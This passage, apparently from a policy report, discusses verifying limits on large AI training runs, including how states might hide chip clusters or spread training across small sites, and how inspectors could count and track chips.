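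A state has more ways to conceal a site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could prevent violations at known sites, if necessary by switching off the chips and continuously checking that they stay off. They think finding hidden sites would be much harder. Company records and other public sources show who owns 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

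A state that actively hides its chips might have a secret cluster equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would probably be difficult to conceal. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions, the larger cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 35 days, less than Anthropic's six-week delay.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a ban on large training runs would push violators to spread the work across smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw around 5 megawatts, half the power draw of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, and 20 of them would hold 100,000 chips. Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that training across many sites will lose little efficiency. The models that developers are known to have trained this way are far smaller than the leading ones, so a verifier can't yet tell how realistic this assumption is. Monitoring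 only the largest data centres would still be a considerable risk.

Inspectors could reduce that risk by tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to make sure none leave, which requires access but no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten would also follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, which they consider feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. This would stop the hidden stock from growing, but inspectors would still have to find any chips already missing when tracking began.
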